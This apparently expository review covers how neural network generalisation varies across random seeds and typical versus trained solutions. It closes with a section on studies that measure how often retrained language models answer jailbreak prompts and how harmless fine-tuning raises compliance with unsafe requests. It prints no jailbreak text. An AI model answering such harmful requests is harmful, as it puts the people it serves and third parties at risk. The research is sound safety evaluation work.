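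Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared typical and trained solutions on up to 600 images from ten classes, far more than guess and check can handle. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight settings that becomes less likely to return to a combination of training and test accuracy the more often it has visited it. The corrections needed to visit all combinations equally often show how many weight settings have each one. They could therefore estimate the most common test accuracy among solutions without drawing solutions one by one. Their largest calculation took 645 hours.

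The following results are for the smallest of their three networks, which has about 76,000 weights, each +1 or −1.

| Images | Training examples | Typical solution | Gradient descent on all examples at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
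| | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues concluded that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. Most of the drop came between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, SGD's advantage rose slightly in three of the six combinations of images and architecture, though by less than the variation between runs. At 600 examples, the two forms of gradient descent were still 5 to 14 percentage points ahead of typical solutions.

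The gap narrows partly because all the error rates fall. On handwritten digits, the ratio of the typical solution's error to that of full-batch gradient descent rose from 1.7 at 30 examples to 2.2 at 600.

A narrower gap between the accuracy of trained networks and the most common accuracy also doesn't mean that trained networks have become more typical. Pakman and colleagues found that solutions concentrate more sharply around the most common accuracy as the training set grows. Near its peak, the logarithm of the number of solutions at a given accuracy falls by roughly half the curvature times the square of the distance from the peak. If the gap halves while the curvature quadruples, solutions as accurate as the trained network are about as rare as before.

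Other experiments favour the volume hypothesis more strongly. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied the Wang–Landau method to a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. Typical solutions had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics to study larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues report that typical solutions in many of those models generalised at least as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD, although in one example the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

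Trained and typical solutions can differ even when their test accuracies match. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. Some were trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, and others were sampled from high-entropy regions of weight space. Both generalised perfectly at first. After memorising new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

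### Why random solutions can generalise

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that random solutions usually generalise well if a sufficiently small teacher network could have produced all the labels, even when the student network is much wider than the teacher.

Their proof relies on guess and check. Let p be the probability that random weights reproduce the teacher exactly. The guesses do not depend on the training data, so we can imagine making them all in advance. After a few times 1/p guesses, one will almost certainly match the teacher, and the procedure stops there at the latest. A guess that mislabels at least a fraction ε of all inputs fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than exp(−εm). The probability that any of these guesses is both bad and consistent with the data is therefore roughly exp(−εm)/p at most. This becomes small once m is somewhat larger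 than log(1/p)/ε. The exact theorem guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)]/ε.

For example, take a student with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, whose parameters each have four possible values, including zero. Suppose the teacher has only 10 hidden neurons. To copy it, the student needs 10 hidden neurons with the right incoming weights and biases, which fixes 1,010 parameters. The output neuron also needs the right bias, the right weights on those 10 neurons and zero weights on the other 990, which fixes another 1,001. The remaining 99,990 parameters can have any value, so p is at least 4^−2,011. The theorem then requires about 28,000 examples for an error below 10% with 99% probability. A classical bound that counts every parameter would require about 1.4 million.

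The theorem also limits the share of bad solutions. For this network and 50,000 examples, solutions with an error of at least 10% make up less than about one part in 10^160 of all solutions for nearly every dataset. But the network has at least 10^60,200 solutions, so the bound still allows more than 10^60,000 bad ones.

To generalise badly, a learning algorithm would have to strongly favour the small set of bad solutions. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when practical algorithms do this. If SGD were at most K times as likely as random sampling to end in any given set of solutions, its probability of finding a bad one would be below K/10^160. Even an enormous K would still make this probability negligible, but the theorem does not give a bound on K for SGD.

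We also don't know whether small teachers exist for real tasks. ResNet18, a standard network, has an error of about 30% on the ImageNet photograph collection. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that for their bound to match this error, the teacher would have to label the photographs without error using only an eighth of ResNet18's width and about 241,000 parameters. Training might fail to find such a network even if it exists.

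*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza et al., 2024) extends the result to noisy labels for networks with binary weights and at least 16 layers. If a fraction e of labels, both training and new, is flipped at random, a typical solution disagrees with about 2e(1 − e) of new labels when the training set is large. At e = 10%, that is 18%, compared with 10% for the best possible classifier. Measured against the correct labels, the typical solution is wrong on about 10% of new inputs because it has memorised the flipped training labels.

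### Probability zero is not impossibility

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved a stronger result for continuous weights. Under their assumptions, a random solution has exactly zero error on new inputs once the number of examples reaches

(dimension of the parameter space) − (dimension of the true set) + 1.

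The true set contains every parameter setting that reproduces the teacher on all inputs. Each training example adds an equation that solutions must satisfy, which typically reduces the dimension of the set of wrong solutions by one. The true set keeps its dimension because its members already satisfy every equation. With enough examples, the set of wrong solutions has a lower dimension than the true set, so a randomly chosen solution has probability zero of being wrong.

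For a continuous network with the layer sizes of the earlier example, the bound is 2,012 examples, one more than the number of parameters needed to copy the teacher. The theorem assumes noiseless outputs, a student that can reproduce the teacher exactly, and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks. In linear networks, the bound depends only on the teacher's size, but in ordinary fully connected networks it grows with the student's width.

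Gradient descent can still end at solutions that have probability zero under random sampling. Suppose a student f(x) = a(b + cx + dx²) should output 0 for every x. It does so whenever a = 0, whatever the values of b, c and d, so the true set has three dimensions and the theorem requires 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 examples. If these are x = 1 and x = 2, a student with a ≠ 0 also fits both when b + cx + dx² is a nonzero multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2), but its output is wrong at every other x. Such students form a two-dimensional set, so a random solution is almost surely not one of them.

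We now train this student by gradient descent with squared error and very small steps. Only part of the vector (b, c, d) affects the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2. The squared length of that part falls at the same rate as a², so whichever is smaller at the start reaches zero. If a reaches zero, the student is correct everywhere. Otherwise, it is correct only on the training examples, which happens with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%, when the starting values are independent standard Gaussians. A third example would eliminate the wrong solutions, but random sampling needs only two examples to avoid them.

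Yoshida and colleagues also tested their bound on handwritten digits. Random sampling required too much computation, so they trained 2,000 LeNet networks with Adam, another variant of gradient descent, until the loss was small. Test losses were low once the number of examples reached the estimated bound. This is encouraging evidence about training, but the theorem covers only random sampling.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

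Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that random initial weights would fall in the region around a trained network where the outputs stay nearly the same. They call this probability the network's local volume. Their method picks random directions from the trained weights and measures how far the weights can move along each one before the outputs change by a set amount.

In N dimensions, volume depends on the Nth power of these distances, so a few long directions can account for nearly all of it. A random sample usually misses them and gives a value far too low. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimates by sampling flat directions more often, using information that the Adam optimiser already stores. No one yet knows how close the results are to the true volumes.

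Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, had an estimated local volume of one in 10^360,000,000. Image classifiers trained with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate "poison" set fit the ordinary training data but generalised worse than normal networks. By the end of training, these poisoned networks also had smaller local volumes. The poisoned network's volume was larger than the normal network's earlier in training, and fell below it at about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

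The smaller final volume agrees with the volume hypothesis. But local volume, including the figure for Pythia, is the chance that an untrained network would behave like the trained model, not the chance that training would produce such a network. Every well-trained language model would have a tiny local volume, even if training produced the same behaviour every time.

Local volume also describes only one region, while many separate regions might contain networks that behave similarly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes that solutions with small volumes could still make up most of the total volume if there are enough of them. In the binary perceptron, for example, isolated solutions vastly outnumber those in dense regions. Local volume may therefore help predict generalisation without showing whether a network is typical. Similarly, *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*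 (2020) found local entropy to be a good predictor of generalisation.

To find the probability that training produces a given behaviour, we would have to measure the set of initial weights from which training leads to it, which Scherlis and Belrose suggest as future work. This could rank networks differently from measuring the volume of the region where training ends, because many training runs can end in a small region.

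### Bad solutions from prepared starts

Poisoned networks come from a modified loss, so they do not show that ordinary training can reach bad solutions. Shengchao Liu and colleagues gave a clearer counterexample in 2020. They used ordinary SGD to train image classifiers first on random labels and then on the correct ones. The final networks fit the correct training labels but generalised poorly. Explicit regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training, prevented this.

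Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that SGD does not find good solutions from every starting point. The random labels had a lasting effect on their networks, whereas Peleg and Hein's networks, which started from random solutions, improved with further training. The outcome depends on where training begins as well as on the volume of the available solutions.

The counterexample is weaker evidence about ordinary training from random weights, because the prepared weights come from a different distribution and may be extremely improbable under standard initialisation. Fine-tuning, however, always starts from weights shaped by earlier training, so results about random initial weights do not automatically apply to it.

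### Why are typical solutions poor in the binary perceptron?

In the binary perceptron, typical solutions generalise worse than those that efficient algorithms find. This does not contradict the theorems on random solutions, because the perceptron lacks the redundancy that makes them useful. Each function it can represent corresponds to exactly one vector of N ±1 weights, so a random vector matches the teacher with probability 2^−N, however simple the teacher is.

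With this value of p, Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem bounds the error of a random solution in a large perceptron by about (log 2)/α, where α is the constraint density. This bound is better than random guessing only if α exceeds 1.39, but above about 1.25 the teacher is typically the only solution left. The theorem is correct for the binary perceptron but gives no information in the range where typical and algorithmic solutions differ.

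Adding weights does not always create useful redundancy. In the random-feature model of Baldassi and colleagues, isolated solutions that generalise poorly remain the majority however many weights the student has. One likely reason is that a weight of +1 or −1 cannot switch off an unnecessary feature. In Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, the students' weights can be zero, which leaves many other parameters free.

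When there are few examples, many different functions fit them, and the learning rule strongly influences which one a network computes. More examples constrain the network's behaviour on similar inputs but may do little to constrain it on unfamiliar ones, where trained networks could remain atypical even if their test accuracy matches that of a random solution.

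## How differently do networks generalise when only the seed changes?

Networks trained from different seeds usually have almost the same accuracy on inputs that resemble the training data. On unfamiliar inputs they can differ widely, and sometimes they split into groups that follow different rules. Training the same network many times is the most direct way to study the distribution over training runs, because it doesn't rely on the flat measure or an infinite-width limit.

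### Lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier from 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. The worst network scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%.

Picard called such extremes "black swans", because computer vision researchers often treat a gap of that size as a real advance. But ten thousand draws from a Gaussian with the same standard deviation would typically span about 1.8 points too, so the extremes are not statistically surprising, and the scan shows no sign of a separate group of bad networks. In a smaller scan of 500 seeds, doubling the training time left the standard deviation at 0.20 points.

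A seed that gives high test accuracy may have produced a better network, or one that happens to suit the particular test images. To distinguish these possibilities, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The single best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

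A run's luck on one half of the images did not predict its luck on the other half, because errors on different images were almost independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% labelled another correctly. The share that labelled both correctly was 21.8%, close to the 22.0% expected if the two events were independent.

This makes it possible to estimate how much the networks truly differ. If image i has error probability ε_i over training runs, independent errors on n test images give a variance of

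(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

Independent errors alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The excess variance comes from real differences in accuracy on the underlying distribution of images. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 points for these differences, and Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033. A similar experiment with 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet gave 0.034.

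If the runs are collectively well calibrated, their accuracy on a finite test set will vary somewhat by chance. Calibration means, for example, that of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. Jordan proved that for a calibrated two-class problem, the expected variance in test accuracy between runs is at least the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. With a 5% error rate and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is at least about 0.16 percentage points, even if every network is equally good.

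The best and worst of the 60,000 networks differed by only 1.4 points of accuracy, so none was a poor classifier. But rare faults are hard to detect from accuracy alone. Failing on one additional input in 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 points, much less than the ordinary variation between runs.

Jordan also found cases where some seeds did produce better networks than others. After only four passes through the training data, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points. Fine-tuning was also unstable for BERT-large, the larger version of Google's pretrained language model BERT. Over 1,000 runs on a small paraphrase-detection task, its true standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base.

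### Fifty language models

Pretraining a language model again costs far more than retraining an image classifier, so researchers have fewer runs to compare. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 new runs of the Pythia language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were combined into training batches.

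Average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Identical answers give κ = 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On two of the tasks, κ settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as for random guesses among four options, a κ of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

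Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size on at least one task. Both models had 410 million weights and had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Statistics of their weights began to deviate from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell. But predicting final performance reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late for a practical early warning.

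These outliers were easy to spot in the training loss, but other differences between seeds can grow while the loss steadily improves. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found this in the same collection. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the probabilities that models from five seeds assigned to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The divergence is zero when two models assign identical probabilities.

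The models became more alike up to about step 256, as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The models agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they differed more after training than before it, when all of them gave nearly uniform probabilities.

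### The same accuracy with different grammar

Differences between seeds are much larger when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final classifier.

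On ordinary MNLI examples, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two networks agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, which is designed to expose shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The table gives results for five kinds of example on which this shortcut fails, where random guessing would score 50%.

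| What the network must notice | Example of a false inference | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object have changed places | The nurse called the guard → The guard called the nurse | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| A prepositional phrase | The pilot near the clerk saw the cooks → The cooks saw the clerk | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| A relative clause | The cooks called the pilot who the clerks met → The pilot called the clerks | 9% | 33% | 67% |
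| A conjunction | The pilots saw the cooks and the clerks → The cooks saw the clerks | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| A passive verb | The pilots were helped by the cooks → The pilots helped the cooks | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The last row shows a typical failure, because every network had it. The results in the other rows depend heavily on the seed. A developer who fine-tuned BERT once and checked only MNLI accuracy could not tell whether the network usually distinguished subjects from objects or never did.

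McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape has many minima that the learning rule favours equally, so small random influences determine which one a run reaches. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Adam Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining simple operations. Most failed to generalise but a small number succeeded, which shows that the unusual networks can be the ones that behave as their designers hoped.

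Image classifiers show the same contrast on a smaller scale. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on new collections of images and estimated the true standard deviation of accuracy on each collection. It was 0.071 points on photographs chosen to match ImageNet, about 0.18 on two collections with unusual renderings or viewpoints, and 0.257 on sketches. A network's accuracy on sketches barely predicted its accuracy on the photographs with unusual viewpoints, so the networks could not be put in a single ranking from robust to fragile. These differences may be so much smaller than BERT's partly because each image collection averages over many kinds of difficulty, whereas each HANS category isolates one.

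### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. More test data of the same kind will not distinguish these networks, so researchers need stress tests, which probe behaviour that the original data leave undetermined.

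A training procedure is underspecified if it can return more than one kind of network, whether the second kind appears in half of all runs or in one run in a billion. To measure how often each kind appears, researchers have to repeat the training many times.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string labelled "true" was properly nested, as in (()), and every one labelled "false" had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore fit the training data perfectly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Strings such as )( distinguish these rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

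All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary examples. On the distinguishing strings, most networks' answers matched either a counting rule or a nesting rule. A smaller group answered according to the first symbol alone, a shortcut that would have failed on many ordinary examples. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the shortcut early in training and later suppressed it only on familiar inputs.

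The 270 networks also differed in depth, number of attention heads per layer, and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), so the overall mixture of results does not measure the effect of the seed alone. Each combination of settings had 15 runs, which paired each of five sets of initial weights with each of three data orders. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on both the settings and the seed, while those with one layer never learned nesting.

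### Clusters in weight space

The groups that appear on unfamiliar inputs can also leave traces in the loss on familiar ones. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took pairs of McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned networks and moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss on ordinary MNLI examples stays low along the line between them, and separated by a barrier if it rises in the middle. Juneja and colleagues grouped the networks by the height of the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair.

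The networks fell into two main clusters. Networks in the larger one tended to use shortcuts based on grammatical structure, while those in the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered collections of words. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS much better than the sharpness of the minimum did. Networks that detect paraphrases split similarly.

More training did not generally eliminate the split between the clusters. In the paraphrase experiment, some networks near the edge of the shortcut cluster drifted towards the other cluster, but those near its centre settled more firmly where they were.

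The split resembles the clusters of solutions in replica theory, but it appears under the distribution over training runs, not the flat measure over solutions. The clusters of runs differed somewhat even in their accuracy on familiar data.

### Two kinds of outcome

A small spread of results across seeds around one typical value has very different consequences from a division into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough networks to distinguish the two patterns. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

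The smallest networks all failed on the longer numbers. Above a certain size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few scores in between. As the networks grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when successes outnumbered failures. A researcher who trained one network at each size could mistake this gradual change in probability for a sudden new capability.

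Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters when they measured the loss on the correct answers, which varies continuously. The split is therefore not just an effect of marking answers right or wrong.

The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs relearned how to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. The distribution of overall training loss across runs had a single smooth peak, so it did not show the two groups. Because these runs shared nearly all their pretrained weights, they may not show how much independently pretrained models would differ.

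A third experiment concerned English questions. To turn "The cat that can swim will eat" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can the cat that swim will eat?" The training questions fit both rules. Most six-layer networks learned the correct rule and scored 100% on questions that distinguish the two, but some learned the simpler rule and scored 0%.

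Suppose that 90% of runs score 100% on such a test and 10% score 0%. The mean is 90%, but no network scores 90%, so a theory that correctly predicted the mean would not describe any of the networks. The standard deviation of 30 points would show that scores vary widely, but not that they fall into two groups.

The minority here is uncommon but not exponentially rare. A single run has a 10% chance of landing in it, and ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one such network. An experiment with three seeds, a common number for large language models, would miss the minority 73% of the time. An exponentially rare outcome would not appear in any feasible number of runs of a large network.

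Whether the minority outcome counts as atypical depends on how its share of runs changes as networks grow. Suppose the probabilities of the two outcomes are proportional to exp(−aN) and exp(−bN), where N is the number of weights and a and b are constants. Doubling N then squares the ratio between them, so a split of 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1, and the minority falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If a few random events early in training decide the outcome instead, adding weights need not make the minority any rarer. It would then remain part of typical behaviour, and a theory that predicted one value for nearly every run would be wrong.

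### How small differences grow

Early training magnifies tiny differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for some time, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Changing a single weight near the start of training was enough for the copies to reach minima separated by a barrier. The same change later in training had much less effect. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise found that an early perturbation of size 10^−7 could lead to a substantial barrier.

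Jordan multiplied one random weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 passes through the CIFAR-10 data, the changed network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

Varying either the initial weights or the data order is enough to make training runs diverge, and varying both adds little to the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights, using five runs for each comparison. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of randomness had contributed independently, the combined figure would have been about 0.0105.

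A seed is therefore not inherently good or bad. If a network turns out badly, retraining from the same seed with one weight slightly changed may give a largely fresh draw from the distribution over runs. But Jordan's result concerns ordinary test images, and does not establish that such a change also gives a fresh draw of the rule a network follows on unfamiliar inputs.

This sensitivity also limits what the perceptron proofs about stable algorithms imply for deep networks. Changing one early batch can alter the trained network so much that deep training may not be stable in the sense those proofs require.

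Kwok and colleagues found that networks were more stable when they were wider or shallower, or when the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose more slowly at the start. No combination of settings removed the instability near initialisation. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning. Stability in weight space does not guarantee similar behaviour on every input, because two networks can have the same loss along the whole line between them and still differ on inputs the loss does not cover.

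### Does scale reduce the differences?

Larger models often agree more closely across seeds, but the evidence is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger Pythia models converged faster late in training. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of average benchmark accuracy across three training seeds was 0.41 to 0.56 points for models with 1.34 billion weights and 0.03 to 0.09 points for models with 3.33 billion.

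A standard deviation estimated from three runs is unreliable. For Gaussian data, it is less than half the true value about 22% of the time. The same study also varied the random selection of training documents while keeping the training seed fixed. For one data source, the standard deviation was 0.45 points in the larger model and 0.26 in the smaller one.

Average benchmark scores can hide differences in particular skills. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with three billion weights each had average scores between 54.0% and 54.5%, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight models, each with 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Substantial differences remained when every model saw the data in the same order.

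Fine-tuned language models can also differ in real quality between seeds. If their errors on separate questions were independent, the variance between seeds could not exceed the usual sampling variance, which comes only from the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between seeds was roughly twice the sampling variance for a model fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

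Larger models sometimes differ more from run to run. BERT-large varied more between fine-tuning runs than BERT-base, and van der Wal and colleagues found outliers among their Pythia runs only at the largest size they studied. In Zhao and colleagues' question experiment, the accuracies of three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while those of six-layer networks split between 100% and 0%. The deeper networks could apply a rule consistently, but the seed affected which rule they applied. In the MMLU experiment, by contrast, a Qwen model three times as large relearned the answer format in every run.

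Increasing model size may therefore remove one difference between seeds, by making a skill reliably learned, and create another, by making a new rule learnable for only some seeds. Variation between seeds can shrink on one task and grow on another, so a falling spread in average accuracy does not show that all behaviour is converging.

Data on large models are scarce. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, each trained from a different seed on 210 billion tokens. The checkpoints were not public, so outside researchers could not test them for differences the original study had not measured. McCoy and colleagues started all their runs from one pretrained BERT, and expected even more variation if they had repeated the pretraining too. None of these experiments combines large models, independent pretraining, hundreds of seeds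 and tests on unfamiliar inputs. The clearest evidence of separate groups comes from small networks and repeated fine-tuning, while studies of larger models mostly compare benchmark scores from three to ten runs.

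## Does safety-relevant behaviour change from one training run to another?

Retraining a language model on the same data can change which harmful requests it answers, even if its safety training stays the same. Some alarming behaviours appear in most runs, so retraining will not remove them. Developers usually train a large model once and test only that model. If they find a failure, it could come from chance events in that run, or from the data and training method, in which case a new model would probably share it.

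### Same data, different failures

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by comparing 150 models with about one billion weights each. Jailbreaks are prompts worded to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The researchers started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models that includes three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing and filtering the training text. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples.

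Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge decided which answers were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals. Its failure profile is the list of these rates for all the prompts. Two models that fail on the same prompts have highly correlated profiles.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two measurements of one model would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this noise with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

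corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ_A ρ_B).

Here ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities of the two profiles, meaning the correlation expected between repeated measurements of the same model. For example, if both reliabilities are 0.95, a measured correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81.

| What two models share | Corrected correlation of failure profiles | Chance that a prompt with a failure rate of at least 90% on one model also has one on the other |
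|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe, but not pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same for every data recipe.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high, so models from different runs share many weaknesses. On the tenth of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from another run on the same data failed only about 7% less often. But the differences were consistent enough to identify a run. Given one model's profile, Chang and colleagues could always pick out the other model from the same pretraining run among 75 candidates. With just fifty randomly chosen prompts, they succeeded 98% of the time. When a model came from an unfamiliar run, they could identify its data recipe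 from its profile in only 24 of 50 cases.

The automatic judge missed many refusals, so it overestimated the average failure rate at 52.8%. An audit against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. The difference between runs remained when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, though the margin of error was wide. It also remained when the team replaced the safety-training data.

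### Repeating a run from the same seed

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. Small differences in how the hardware added numbers made the weights differ from the first training step onward. After safety training, models from different runs with this seed had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from the same run. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two averages.

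The researchers could not detect a benefit from sharing only the initial weights or only the data order. Jordan had found that a tiny change at the start of training could alter a network's errors on ordinary images almost as much as changing the seed would. The reruns suggest the same is largely true of jailbreak failures, at least for the one seed tested. Recording the seed is therefore not enough to reproduce a model's weaknesses on such hardware.

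### How often models fail

The data recipe influenced how often models failed more than it influenced which prompts succeeded. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety-training examples. The 95% interval for the data recipe's share is 12% to 70%, so it is unclear whether the recipe matters more than the pretraining run.

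These findings are compatible because a correlation is not affected by differences in average level. If a data recipe raised a model's failure rate by five points on every prompt, that model's correlation with any other model would stay the same.

Still, a single model's average failure rate is a poor estimate of its data recipe's average. The standard error of that estimate was 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation of the recipe averages (3.5 points). In 23.4% of comparisons between two recipes, using one model from each reversed the order given by the six-model averages.

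The largest models in the study had one billion weights, far fewer than the most capable current models. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues also tested smaller models. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These three values do not show a trend that could be extended to much larger models. The main obstacle to testing larger models is compute, since repeating a single one-billion-weight pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours.

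The study's 75 pretraining runs show ordinary variation well but provide little evidence about very rare runs. If one run in 1,000 produced a much more dangerous model, there would be a 93% chance that none of the 75 did. The observed spread cannot show whether such runs exist, because a small separate group of them would leave the measured standard deviation almost unchanged.

### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

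Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two general question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds per combination. They measured each model's harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination, so the direction of the change was typical across fine-tuning runs, but the amount varied. It varied most for a model with one billion weights, which scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after four passes through the data, depending on the seed.

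Part of that spread probably came from random choices in generating the answers. With 440 requests and scores near 0.78, these choices could produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Five scores would then span up to 4.6 points on average, about half the observed range. The rest suggests real differences between the models, although the observed range tends to exaggerate them because it is the widest of many measured.

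Fraser and colleagues repeated their tests at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next token, and attributed the remaining variation to the training seed. However, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 5% to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance when researchers repeated them at temperature zero on the same model. Hardware effects and inconsistent judging could both contribute to this switching.

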